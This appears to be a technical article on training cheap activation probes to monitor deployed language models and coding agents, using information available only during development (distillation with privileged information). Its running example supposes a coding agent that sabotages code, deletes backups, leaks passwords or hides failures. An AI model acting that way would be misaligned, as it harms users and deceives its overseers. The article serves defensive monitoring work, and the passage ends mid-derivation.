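# Training cheap deployment monitors with information available only during development

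## Monitors, and information that exists only during development

A monitor is a classifier that scores the inputs, outputs or actions of a deployed AI system for signs of harm, error or misconduct. Companies that serve large language models use monitors to refuse requests for help with weapons, stop a coding agent before it wipes a database, and select conversations for a person to read. Any interaction could be harmful, so developers want to run the monitor on all of them, which means it has to be small. During development, they can examine a few thousand examples more thoroughly by paying experts to read them slowly, checking claims against the web, or asking a model the same question fifty times and comparing the answers. The monitor won't have this information once it is deployed. Machine learning researchers call it privileged information and have studied how to train classifiers with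 it since 2006.

### Why the monitor has to be cheap

The obvious monitor is a second language model that reads everything the first one reads and writes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that this could double the cost of a service if the two models are about equally capable. Smaller models are still expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put the overhead of guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 23.7% for the company's first system of this type.

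A probe avoids most of the expense. It is a small classifier, often linear, whose input is the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score. Published savings vary with what the researchers compare. Kramár and colleagues report costs over 10,000 times lower than those of language-model classifiers. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report a factor of about a million. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computation, an illustrative figure because the real one is confidential. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), copying the activations out of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay for single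 requests and a 0.067% delay for batches of eight, not counting the probe itself. By any of these estimates, a probe costs very little to run. When Anthropic used a probe to screen exchanges and sent only the suspicious ones to its larger classifiers, the total overhead fell to roughly 1%.

Probes are sometimes less accurate than language-model monitors. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to flag "high-stakes" conversations, those in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. One probe also flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". However, in preliminary comparisons in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025),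 activation monitors outscored several much larger models. A team that has committed to using a probe cannot fix its errors by making it much bigger, but it can improve the training data, and a small number of examples may help considerably. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts the number of labelled examples needed to train a linear probe in the tens to hundreds, and McKenzie and colleagues obtained a clear improvement by adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used.

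### What developers can learn from a sample

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each command before the agent runs it. Anthropic's engineers describe a fast first stage that produces a single yes-or-no token and a second stage that reasons in writing about the actions the first one flags. Outside the live service, Anthropic could use far more computation and human effort. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model re-graded flagged sessions for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it, 1,053 paid testers took part in a controlled study of dangerous commands, and the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used these checks to evaluate and harden the classifier and does not describe them as training targets, but a developer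 could train a monitor on this kind of information.

As a running example, suppose a company offers a coding agent that produces one million transcripts a day. Each transcript is the full record of a session, including the user's requests, the agent's messages, its commands and their results. One transcript in 1,000 is seriously bad, meaning the agent sabotaged the code, leaked a password or hid a failure. A linear probe scores every transcript. The company can afford 5,000 expert reviews in total, enough to cover 0.5% of one day's transcripts. If the team chose those 5,000 transcripts at random, it could expect about five to be bad.

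The vocabulary for the rest follows from this picture.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment input (x) | What the monitor can read in use | The transcript, or the agent's activations as it works |
| Privileged information (z) | What developers know about a training example but the monitor will not have | An expert's notes after running the code |
| Label (y) | The property the monitor should predict | Whether the transcript contains sabotage |
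| Teacher | A model, person or pipeline that uses z to produce training targets | The expert, or a model that reads the expert's notes |
| Soft label | A probability in place of yes or no | "70% likely to be sabotage" |
| Student | The cheap monitor that learns from those targets and sees only x | The probe |
| Baseline | The same student, trained on ordinary labels without z | The same probe, trained on yes-or-no labels alone |

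Whether a piece of information belongs to x or z depends as much on engineering as on the nature of the information. Anthropic hardened its auto-mode classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and what state its files are in. Such facts are privileged only while the monitor lacks access to them. When a useful fact is easy to fetch at run time, fetching it is simpler than training a student to work without it.

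Three measures recur. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. At 1%, the invented probe would flag 9,990 harmless transcripts a day, twice the whole review budget. At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newer system refused harmless queries during a month of real traffic, it would flag about 500. (What fraction of all flagged transcripts are bad is a separate matter, and depends on how rare bad ones are.)

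AUROC is the chance that a random bad case, such as a sabotaged transcript, scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but their best probe missed more than half of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms for a real service. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a variant that gives weight to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

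The third measure compares the student with its teacher:

gap recovered = (student score − baseline score) / (teacher score − baseline score)

If the baseline probe scores 0.80, the teacher 0.90 and the student 0.84, the student has recovered 40% of the gap. This share can also be zero or negative. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) predicted purchases in an online shop, with clicks and additions to the cart as privileged information. On a rescaled AUROC, the baseline scored 63.13, the teacher 73.23 and the student 62.88, so the student recovered about −2.5% of the gap. This is best read as no recovery, because the difference between student and baseline is within the variation between training runs.

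### Where the idea came from

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, first wrote of "learning using hidden information" in a 2006 afterword to one of his books. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed the idea as "learning using privileged information". They objected that the teacher in ordinary machine learning does little more than supply the right answers, whereas a human teacher also explains, comments and compares. They therefore replaced each training pair (x, y) with a triple (x, z, y), where z holds the explanation, and hoped that the learner would need fewer examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, note that theory gives far better guarantees when some rule separates the training examples without error, so that 320 examples can be enough where 100,000 would otherwise be needed. A good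 explanation might bring a problem without such a rule closer to this case.

In their best-known example, a surgeon needs to know during an operation whether a piece of tissue is cancerous. The classifier must predict cancer or no cancer (y) from an image of the biopsy (x). For past patients there is also a pathologist's written report (z), but consulting a pathologist during surgery takes too long. The report can express doubt that a yes-or-no label leaves out, for example by mentioning "small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin" in an uncertain case. Privileged information can also include events that happen after the prediction is needed. When the task is to predict the outcome of surgery from what doctors knew beforehand, the hospital's records of past patients also include later complications.

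Distillation began with a different problem, the computation needed to run an ensemble of models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed that averaging the predictions of many models nearly always improves accuracy, but may take too much computation to offer to a large number of users. They trained one smaller model to reproduce what the ensemble had learned. The ensemble (the teacher) and the smaller model (the student) receive the same input, and the teacher's advantage is its size.

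In *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) combined Hinton's distillation with Vapnik's privileged information. In their version of the biopsy example, an oncologist writes the report. They first consider having the student predict the report from the image and use that prediction to help classify the image, but reject this because writing the report is probably harder than spotting the cancer. In their procedure, generalized distillation, a teacher learns to predict the label from the report and then gives every training example a soft label. The student, which sees only images, learns to match a blend of the soft and true labels, in proportions the developer sets through the training loss. This is Hinton's distillation when the teacher is a larger model with the same input as the student, and Vapnik's privileged information when the teacher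 has a richer description of each case. For a monitor, a large language model that grades the same transcript the probe sees is Hinton's kind of teacher, while an expert who has also run the code is Vapnik's.

Safety work still uses this scheme. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), the teacher sees a description of the user's intent, while the student must respond from the image and the request alone. The student is the deployed assistant rather than a monitor, but the information is divided in the same way.

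### Supplying labels and accompanying them

Privileged information can do two quite different jobs, and results about one say little about the other.

Information available only during development may supply labels where none existed. In the invented service, an ordinary transcript has no label y until the expert reviews it. The expert runs the code, discovers that the agent's "cleanup" deleted the backups, and marks the transcript as sabotage. The team can then discard the expert's notes and train the probe as usual. The gain will depend on how many labels the team can afford and how often they are right. Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow for an automated form of this, in which a trained teacher produces soft labels for examples that have x and z but no y.

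Information available only during development may instead accompany labels that already exist. Suppose the company's testers planted the sabotage, so the team knows the right answer for every transcript, and the experts then add notes on how the sabotage worked. The baseline probe has the same labels, so the notes are worth collecting only if the student learns something from them that the labels don't provide, which is much harder to achieve. The triples (x, z, y) describe this situation, and most of the theory is about it.

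Provodin and colleagues found that earlier research had confused the effect of a teacher's privileged information with the effect of having the teacher label extra examples. One analysis had shown that distillation from a privileged teacher makes a student's estimates less variable, but the teacher in that analysis also labelled unlabelled examples. They argue that most of the benefit appears to come from those additional examples. When they repeated the derivation for a linear model with no unlabelled examples, distillation made the estimates slightly more variable.

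### Two conditions for success

Vapnik and Izmailov's account implies two requirements, which Provodin and colleagues set out explicitly:

1. The teacher, using z, must be more accurate than the best rule the student can find from x alone.
2. The teacher's knowledge must be expressible in terms of x, in a way that improves the student's rule.

The first is easy to check by scoring teacher and baseline on the same held-out cases, but it is also easy to assume without checking. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers approved or refused commands as they came up, including one clearly dangerous command each. They stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. A team that used such approvals as labels would be training its monitor on worse judgments than it could get from a classifier it could already run. An expert with an hour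 and a copy of the repository should do far better, but the team needs to measure that too.

Even a good teacher can be useless if the second condition fails. If the expert notices that the agent commented out a failing test, the evidence is in the transcript, and a probe could in principle learn to respond to it. If the expert found the sabotage by opening a file that the transcript never shows, the verdict may be correct, but the probe may have nothing to learn it from. The biopsy example is more favorable than most. Vapnik and Izmailov remark that everything in the pathologist's report originates in the image, so the report cannot support a better rule than the best one available from the image, but it can make that rule easier to find. In the surgery example, the teacher may know about complications that no student could infer from the doctor's notes from the week before.

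The second condition has no comparably simple check short of training the student. Provodin and colleagues tried four real datasets, from online shopping, health surveys, medical records and astronomy. The teacher beat the baseline on all four, but the distilled student never improved on the baseline by more than noise. Every training example in those experiments already had a label, so the result is evidence against using privileged information in addition to labels, but it doesn't show how much privileged information can help by supplying labels.

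## The training procedure, step by step

Generalized distillation trains a student in three steps, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues set out for any pair of classifiers:

1. **Fit the teacher.** Train a classifier to predict the label y from the privileged information z.
2. **Compute soft labels.** Run the teacher on the training examples and record its probability that each one is bad, softened by a temperature T.
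3. **Fit the student.** Train a second classifier that reads only the deployment input x. Penalize it for departing from the true ("hard") label and from the soft label, with a weight λ (lambda) on the soft one.

The team then throws the teacher and z away and deploys the student.

### The loss

For a monitor with two classes, bad and harmless, the student minimizes

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − λ) · ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + λ · ℓ(sᵢ, pᵢ) ]

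where

ℓ(a, p) = −a ln p − (1 − a) ln(1 − p)  and  sᵢ = σ(tᵢ / T)

- n is the number of training examples, and i picks out one of them.
- yᵢ is the hard label, 1 for bad and 0 for harmless.
- pᵢ is the student's probability that the example is bad, computed from xᵢ alone.
- tᵢ is the teacher's raw score, the logarithm of its odds that the example is bad. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns it into a probability.
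- sᵢ is the soft label.
- ℓ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when p equals the target a and grows without limit as the student becomes confident in the wrong direction.
- λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the student is the baseline. At 1 it copies the teacher and ignores the hard labels.
- T is a positive number. At 1 it leaves the teacher's probability alone, and higher values pull it toward 50%.

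A temperature of T = 2 replaces the teacher's odds with their square root. If the teacher gives a transcript a 98% chance of being bad, the odds drop from 49:1 to 7:1, and the soft label becomes 87.5%. Softening is most useful with many classes, because it makes it easier to see which wrong classes the teacher scored highest. A two-class monitor has only one wrong class, so it doesn't get this benefit. Softening also distorts the scores of rare events. At T = 2, a transcript that the teacher rates 0.1% likely to be bad gets a soft label of about 3%. It makes sense to start at T = 1 and raise it only if that helps on held-out data.

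### One transcript by hand

Take a transcript in which the expert found sabotage, so y = 1. The teacher gives it 0.7 and the half-trained probe gives it 0.4. With λ = 0.5 and T = 1:

- hard part: ℓ(1, 0.4) = −ln 0.4 = 0.916
- soft part: ℓ(0.7, 0.4) = −0.7 ln 0.4 − 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.795
- loss: 0.5 × 0.916 + 0.5 × 0.795 = 0.855

A single target of 0.85, halfway between the hard label and the teacher's score, gives the same number: ℓ(0.85, 0.4) = −0.85 ln 0.4 − 0.15 ln 0.6 = 0.855. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two penalties always combine into one with target (1 − λ)y + λs. A team can therefore compute the blended targets once, store them in place of the labels, and run its usual probe-training code, provided that code accepts fractional labels.

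In the merged form, the teacher contributes by changing the target. For a linear probe, the correction to the weights is proportional to the target minus the current score. That difference is 0.45 here, compared with 0.6 for the hard label alone, and training stops pushing this transcript's score upward once it reaches 0.85. A blatant case that the teacher rates 0.99 would have a target of 0.995, while a harmless transcript that the teacher rates 0.7 would have a target of 0.35. So on examples that already have labels, the teacher only affects how confident the probe is trained to be about each case. This may be useful, but it is much less information than the expert's notes contain.

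Some implementations soften the student's output as well as the teacher's, and multiply the soft part of the loss by T² so that it does not shrink as the temperature rises. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, in which the two parts of the loss merge into a single target only when T = 1.

### What the teacher should read

In the original procedure, the teacher's only input is z. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that a good explanation is a specialized language that makes the problem simple enough for a simple teacher to learn from few examples. Medical reports, for example, describe only medical matters, whereas pixels can also depict buildings. But a teacher limited to z can't use evidence that is only in x. For example, a sandbox log may show that the agent switched off a test without showing that the user had asked for it.

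*Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of teacher on three public collections of search results, Yahoo, Istella and Web30k. Each collection pairs each query with a list of documents, and the model has to rank the relevant documents at the top. The researchers created privileged information by withholding from the student the features most strongly correlated with relevance (200 of 700 on Yahoo, 50 of 220 on Istella and 40 of 136 on Web30k).

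Their measure, NDCG@8, scores the first eight places in the list. A relevant document gets 1/log₂(1 + place) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and so on down to 0.32 for eighth. The final score is the total divided by the total for the best possible order. A query with one relevant document, ranked third, scores 0.5. The measure suits a monitor whose reviewers read only the top of the queue.

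| Dataset | Baseline | Teacher on z alone | Its student | Teacher on x and z | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.566 |
| Istella | 0.402 | 0.364 | 0.380 | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Web30k | 0.241 | 0.174 | 0.205 | 0.249 | 0.252 |

With the combined teacher, the student beat the baseline on all three datasets. It recovered about half the gap between the baseline and the teacher on Yahoo and two thirds on Istella. On Web30k that gap is hardly larger than the variation between runs, so the fraction recovered means little. The z-only teacher helped the student on Yahoo but hurt it on the other two, where the teacher itself was worse than the baseline. Self-distillation, in which the teacher has no privileged information, scored 0.522, 0.402 and 0.241, almost the same as the baseline, so the gains came from z rather than from softening the labels.

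The combined teacher does not always produce the better student. When Yang and colleagues switched to a loss that compares documents in pairs, the z-only student on Yahoo scored 0.586 and the combined one 0.585. But under both losses and on all three datasets, whichever of the two teachers scored higher also produced the better student. A team can therefore fit both teachers, score them on held-out cases and keep the better one, which takes little extra work. This rule does not always hold, since in the same researchers' Amazon data the strongest of several combined teachers did not produce the best student. The researchers also chose when to stop each training run by its score on the test data, which inflates all the scores in the table.

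A monitor's teacher could do worse than the baseline too. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a linear probe trained on 100 examples predicted whether a reasoning model's final answer would be unsafe. It was more accurate than GPT-4.1 or human annotators who read the model's written reasoning. Annotators who had seen the probe's training examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they relied on irrelevant cues such as length.

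### How much weight to give the teacher

Yang and colleagues put their weight α on the hard labels, so their α corresponds to 1 − λ. After allowing for the difference in scale between the two parts of the loss, they found that the student did best only when the teacher's part dominated. The nominal value of α had appeared to matter little, since on Istella and Web30k every α they tried up to 0.95 kept an improvement of more than 2.5% over the baseline. But on Yahoo the teacher's part of the loss was about 20 times as large as the hard-label part, so an α of 0.95 makes the two weighted parts about equal.

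Soft labels can also make a student worse. Tanna and colleagues trained small neural networks on five simple datasets, and the students reached a mean AUROC of 0.863 with no weight on the soft labels (λ = 0), 0.829 with λ = 0.7, and 0.814 with λ = 1. These teachers had no privileged information, the datasets were small, and each setting had a single run, so the result doesn't settle whether privileged teachers help. I would not trust any default value of λ across projects. A team should try several values on held-out data, including 0, and check the actual size of the two parts of the loss.

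### Labelling traffic nobody reviewed

So far every example has had a hard label. If the fitted teacher also scores examples without one, the student learns from hard labels where they exist and from the teacher's soft labels elsewhere.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The privileged information was the original photograph, and the student got the same photograph with random noise added. Only 300 images had labels. The teacher learned from those 300 and then produced soft labels for all 50,000 training images, and the student learned from the 300 hard labels and the 50,000 soft ones. It was significantly more accurate than a student trained on the 300 labels alone. The student did not improve when the researchers distilled on only the 300 labelled images, so in this experiment the teacher helped only by labelling extra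 examples.

The results of Yang and colleagues fit this pattern. In their main experiments, only 2% to 9% of the training queries had any document with a positive label, and sabotage monitors have even fewer positives to learn from. When Yang and colleagues varied the relevance threshold, the student's lead over the baseline grew as positive labels became rarer. Its lead over self-distillation grew too, so z was contributing something beyond the additional labels.

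Yang and colleagues treated queries with no positive label as unlabelled. When they instead counted every document in those queries as irrelevant, the student's score over the first 16 places fell from 0.592 to 0.547 on Yahoo and from 0.281 to 0.266 on Web30k. Their explanation, that a list of zeros doesn't show which document is better, is specific to ranking. For a monitor, the simpler reason to avoid this is that some unreviewed transcripts contain sabotage, and labelling them harmless trains the probe to miss it.

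The teacher needs z for each example it labels. In CIFAR-10 the clean photographs are readily available, but an expert's notes exist only for the transcripts the expert has read, so a teacher that depends on them cannot label any others. The solution is to use the expert's verdict as y on a few thousand transcripts and choose a z that a machine can collect on a hundred thousand, such as the result of rerunning the agent's code. Collecting this z is too slow for live traffic but practical on a sample.

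If z is missing for some examples, their soft labels will be less reliable. *HME-PFD* (2026) describes this problem in data where some examples have rich privileged features and others have none, and proposes using the pattern of missing features to guide how the student learns from each example. A simpler precaution is to leave out the examples without z or give them less weight.

Weighting needs some care in any case. If a team simply adds up the loss over 3,500 reviewed transcripts and 100,000 unreviewed ones, the soft labels will swamp the hard ones whatever λ says. Lopez-Paz and colleagues blame poor weighting of this kind for drops in accuracy at some temperatures. Averaging the two parts separately keeps λ meaningful:

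L = (1 − λ) · [average of ℓ(y, p) over reviewed examples] + λ · [average of ℓ(s, p) over all examples with a soft label]

### Why the teacher should not score its own training examples

A flexible teacher can memorize its training set. It then gives a sabotage transcript from that set a score of something like 0.999. This soft label is nearly the same as the hard one, so it adds nothing for the student. Worse, the teacher's scores are far more confident on these examples than they would be on new ones.

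Tanna and colleagues measured how severe this problem can be. Their teachers are large models for tabular data, which take the whole labelled training set as input along with the case to be predicted. On a typical five-class problem, such a teacher spreads its probability over two or three classes for a case outside its training set, but puts more than 99.9% on the recorded answer for a case in it. The same problem arises when a team uses a language model as the teacher and puts reviewed transcripts in its prompt as examples. If the team asks the model to score one of those transcripts, it can copy the answer from the prompt.

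The remedy is to score each example with a teacher that has not been fitted on it:

1. Divide the labelled examples into five groups.
2. Fit a teacher on four groups and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat until every group has scores.

Statisticians call this method cross-fitting. Tanna and colleagues compared three, five and ten groups on 20 datasets and found no detectable difference between the resulting students. Dao, Kamath and colleagues proved in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) that without cross-fitting, a student can fail even when its teacher does well on new data, because the student learns only from the teacher's scores on data the teacher was trained on. In their experiments on credit records, with a teacher of 500 decision trees, cross-fitting raised the student's AUROC by up to 4 percentage points.

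Dao and colleagues also address the opposite problem, a teacher too simple to have learned the task. Cross-fitting doesn't help here, and a student trained only on the teacher's scores learns the teacher's errors. To reduce these errors, they correct each soft target by a fraction of the difference between the hard label and the teacher's probability. The (1 − λ) term in the ordinary loss also counteracts the errors, but only on examples that have a hard label.

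A team with plenty of labels can skip the groups and train the teacher and the student on separate data. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) did this with image classifiers large enough to memorize their training data, and found that the classifiers still produced usefully soft scores on images they had not been trained on.

The cases reserved for the final test must stay out of the teacher's training set as well as the student's. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) showed that soft labels can pass on some of what a teacher has memorized about examples the student never trains on. A student might then do well on the test cases because its teacher had memorized their answers.

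### Forerunners in computer security

The same problem arose earlier in malware and network attack detection, where the most informative evidence takes too long to gather during an attack. *Extending Detection with Privileged Information via Generalized Distillation* (Celik and McDaniel, 2018) applied the procedure to three detection tasks, with teachers that took both x and z as input.

In the malware task, the detector assigns a malicious program to one of nine families. Its deployment input is a count of byte pairs in the file, which is quick to compute. The privileged information is a count of instructions in the disassembled code, which is slow to extract and varies with the disassembler. The second task is to spot "fast-flux" domains, whose operators keep changing the internet address behind a name to hide their servers. Its privileged information includes registration records and location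 lookups that take minutes or hours. The third task is to recognize people from photographs, with cropped and aligned faces as the privileged information.

On malware, the distilled network was 92.6% accurate. The better of two ordinary detectors reached 91.8% on the same input, and the best model with full access to z reached 96.6%. On fast-flux domains, the corresponding figures were 97.5%, 96.5% and 99.5%. The gains over the ordinary detectors are small, and distillation may not be the cause, because the distilled models were neural networks while the ordinary detectors were random forests and support vector machines.

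The face task is a fairer test because all the models were networks of the same design. Ordinary training gave 66.5% accuracy, and distillation raised this by up to 11.2%, with the best result at λ = 0.2. However, Celik and McDaniel chose λ and T on the same cases they used to report accuracy, which favors the distilled model. The settings also mattered a great deal. In the worst case on the other two tasks, distillation was 8.2% less accurate than ordinary training.

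Their longer companion paper, *Detection under Privileged Information* (Celik, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), gives another reason to keep a feature out of the deployed detector. Attackers can easily change some features, such as port numbers, in the next version of their malware. The researchers used these features to train the detector but did not give it access to them in deployment. A team monitoring a capable agent might treat the agent's own comments on its code the same way.

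The companion paper also tests the alternative that Lopez-Paz and colleagues rejected, estimating z from x at run time. On fast-flux domains, this raised a random forest from 96.5% to 98.6%, close to the 99% it achieved with the real z. But the estimate has to be specific to each case. When Yang and colleagues ran their combined teachers with each missing feature set to its average, the score on Yahoo dropped to 0.357, far below the baseline's 0.517. Estimating z well also adds work to every prediction, which may be too much for a monitor that runs on all traffic.

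Some later security detectors use distillation without privileged information. *LENS-XAI* (2025), on network intrusions, and *Unlearning to Protect* (2026), on malware traffic from connected devices, mix hard and soft labels in much the same way, but their teachers are simply larger models.

Computer vision research has stayed closer to the original idea. In *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026), the teacher and student have the same architecture and capacity, but only the teacher gets the privileged images of the object to follow. This avoids the confusion in the malware comparison. In *Enhancing Object Detection with Privileged Information* (2026), the student matches the teacher's internal features at one layer rather than its soft labels. A linear probe has no internal layers to match, so this variant would need a somewhat larger student.

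For sabotage monitors in particular, distilled probes also compete with probes trained without a teacher. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on statements that the surrounding text shows to be false. These labels are easy to produce in quantity and do not depend on the monitored model, so developers can reuse them across models.

### The procedure in the running example

The company with the coding agent sends its experts both sessions in which testers planted sabotage and sessions that an older classifier flagged. Otherwise, nearly all of its 5,000 expert reviews would go to harmless sessions. Suppose 10% of the sessions it sends turn out to be bad.

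1. **Divide the reviews.** The team uses 3,500 transcripts for fitting, 500 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.
2. **Collect z by machine.** It reruns the agent's code in a sandbox for every reviewed transcript and for 100,000 unreviewed ones chosen at random, and records test results, changed files and network connections. At the service's rate of one bad transcript in 1,000, about 100 of the unreviewed ones should be bad.
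3. **Check the teacher.** It fits one teacher on the sandbox records and another on the records plus the transcript, with the experts' verdicts as labels. If neither beats the baseline probe on the tuning set, the team stops and looks for better information.
4. **Score the reviewed transcripts.** It divides the 3,500 into five groups of 700 and scores each group with a teacher fitted on the other 2,800.
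5. **Score the unreviewed ones.** It refits the better teacher on all 3,500 and runs it on the 100,000.
6. **Fit the probe.** It trains on the agent's activations with the separately averaged loss, at T = 1 and λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and keeps the version that does best on the tuning set.

The teacher's scores need correcting in step 5. The teacher learned from a sample in which one transcript in 10 was bad, so it will overestimate the danger in ordinary traffic, where the rate is one in 1,000. If the bad transcripts are otherwise alike in both samples, the team can correct this by multiplying the teacher's odds by the ratio of the two base rates, also expressed as odds, which is (1/999) ÷ (1/9), or about 0.009. A score of 0.7 then becomes about 0.02. Without the correction, the soft labels would train the probe to overestimate how common sabotage is.

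In step 6, λ = 0 is the baseline probe, trained on the 3,500 verdicts alone. If it wins, the company should deploy it.

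## Which signals can help a student that never sees them

Theory can't predict whether a particular signal will make a better student, but it narrows down where a gain could come from and rules out some signals, no matter how good the teacher is.

### With unlimited data, the teacher makes no difference

Suppose many of the coding agent's sessions look the same to the probe. In each one, the agent runs a cleanup script, reports success and stops. In 30% of these sessions, the script deleted the backups. A sandbox rerun reveals which ones, so a teacher that reads the sandbox records scores 30% of the sessions near 1 and the rest near 0. The probe has to give them all the same score. The score that minimizes its loss is the average of its targets, 0.3, which is also the score it would have learned from the experts' yes-or-no labels.

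The same holds for any calibrated teacher, meaning one whose scores match the true frequency of bad cases among examples with the same x and z. Write E[y | x] for the share of bad cases among examples with deployment input x. Then

E[teacher's score | x] = E[ E[y | x, z] | x ] = E[y | x]

Given enough data and a student that can learn any function of x, distillation and ordinary labels therefore lead to the same monitor.

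*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a version of this for language models. In on-policy self-distillation, the student attempts a problem, and the teacher, a copy of the same model that also has a worked solution, scores each token of the attempt. The best possible student matches the teacher's predictions averaged over everything the student can't see. The loss that remains, which no amount of training can remove, equals the information that the hidden solution gives about the teacher's choice once the student's input is known. For the cleanup sessions, with a perfect teacher, this loss is 0.61 per session in the units of the cross-entropy loss.

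*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example of a signal that helps the teacher but not the student. The student writes a string of random bits, which counts as correct only if all the bits are equal. The teacher also sees the last bit of the student's attempt, so it repeats that bit at every position and is always correct. But the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written so far, so the teacher's average prediction at each position is 50%. The student already predicts this, so distillation doesn't change it. With ten bits, the teacher succeeds every time and the student succeeds once in 512 attempts on average.

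The equation assumes that the teacher reads x as well as z. A teacher that reads only z can be calibrated on its own input and still mislead the student. If z is unrelated to x, this teacher's average score is the same for every x, so its student learns nothing. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason z-only teachers can do harm. A temperature above 1 can also break the equation, because softening the scores shifts their average.

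Replacing hard labels with calibrated soft ones does not change which linear probe has the lowest expected loss, because cross-entropy is linear in its target and every probe's expected loss stays the same. This is true even though one might expect a weak student, such as a linear probe, to gain more than a flexible one. A weak student gains only if the teacher changes something besides the average target. The teacher might identify examples to leave out, supply intermediate features to learn, or make a good solution easier for the training algorithm to find.

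The other possible gains come from relaxing the remaining assumptions. A student trained on a few thousand reviews has not reached its limit, and a good teacher may bring it closer. The recorded labels may also be wrong. If annotators read only the transcripts and missed the deleted backups, a probe trained on their labels converges on their judgments, errors included. Labels from a sandbox rerun change what it converges on. Finally, the equation applies to the mix of cases in the training data. If testers planted all the sabotage in that data, a probe may learn to recognize the testers' style. A sandbox teacher that scores real traffic provides targets for the cases the probe will monitor in deployment.

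Hossain and colleagues tested how much the hidden solution mattered at different points by cutting off attempts at mathematics problems partway through and letting either the student or the teacher finish them. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model's original attempt had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. They then trained only on attempts with verified answers, where the hidden solution made the least difference. This beat the standard method by 0.59 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 3.05 points at 8 billion. The comparison is confounded because most of the excluded attempts had hit the length limit before giving any answer, so they couldn't teach the student how to finish.

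*VC-OPD* (2026) compares four kinds of information given to a teacher that trains a model to answer questions about images: the correct answer, the reasoning, a general caption, and a visual cue tied to the question. The cue transferred to the student better than its effect on the teacher would suggest, and the teacher's accuracy did not determine how well its student did. A student can learn to find the relevant part of an image, but it has no access to the correct answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, takes a similar rule from robotics. Privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives when deployed, and harmful if the student has to memorize or presuppose it.

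### The case for faster learning

The original argument for privileged information is that it can help a student learn from fewer examples. The argument was made for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with a margin on each side. When no boundary separates the training examples cleanly, each example gets a slack value that measures how far it falls on the wrong side of its margin. Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain that if a teacher could supply the slack values, the remaining problem would have a clean boundary. The guaranteed limit on error would then shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, rather than the slower 1/√n.

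Nobody can look at a transcript and state its slack value. SVM+, the algorithm that Vashist and Vapnik proposed in 2009, estimates it from the privileged information instead:

slack of example i = w*·zᵢ + b*

The algorithm learns the student's boundary and this correcting function together, and afterwards the team keeps only the boundary. An ordinary SVM trained on 3,500 transcripts must fit 3,500 slack values. If z consists of ten sandbox measurements, SVM+ fits 11 numbers instead. An expert's note that the user may have asked for the deletion is a suitable z, because it marks a transcript as difficult without changing its label.

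In 2015, Lopez-Paz and colleagues extended the argument to generalized distillation with λ = 1. They assume three bounds, each up to a constant factor:

- student trained on labels: error above the true rule ≤ Cₛ/√n + εₛ
- teacher trained on labels: error above the true rule ≤ Cₜ/n + εₜ
- student trained on the teacher's scores: error above the teacher ≤ Cₛ/n^α + εₗ

Here Cₛ and Cₜ are the capacities of the student and the teacher, that is, how wide a range of rules each can fit. Each ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and α lies between ½ and 1. The bounds for the teacher and for the student that copies it add up to

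(Cₛ + Cₜ)/n^α + εₗ + εₜ

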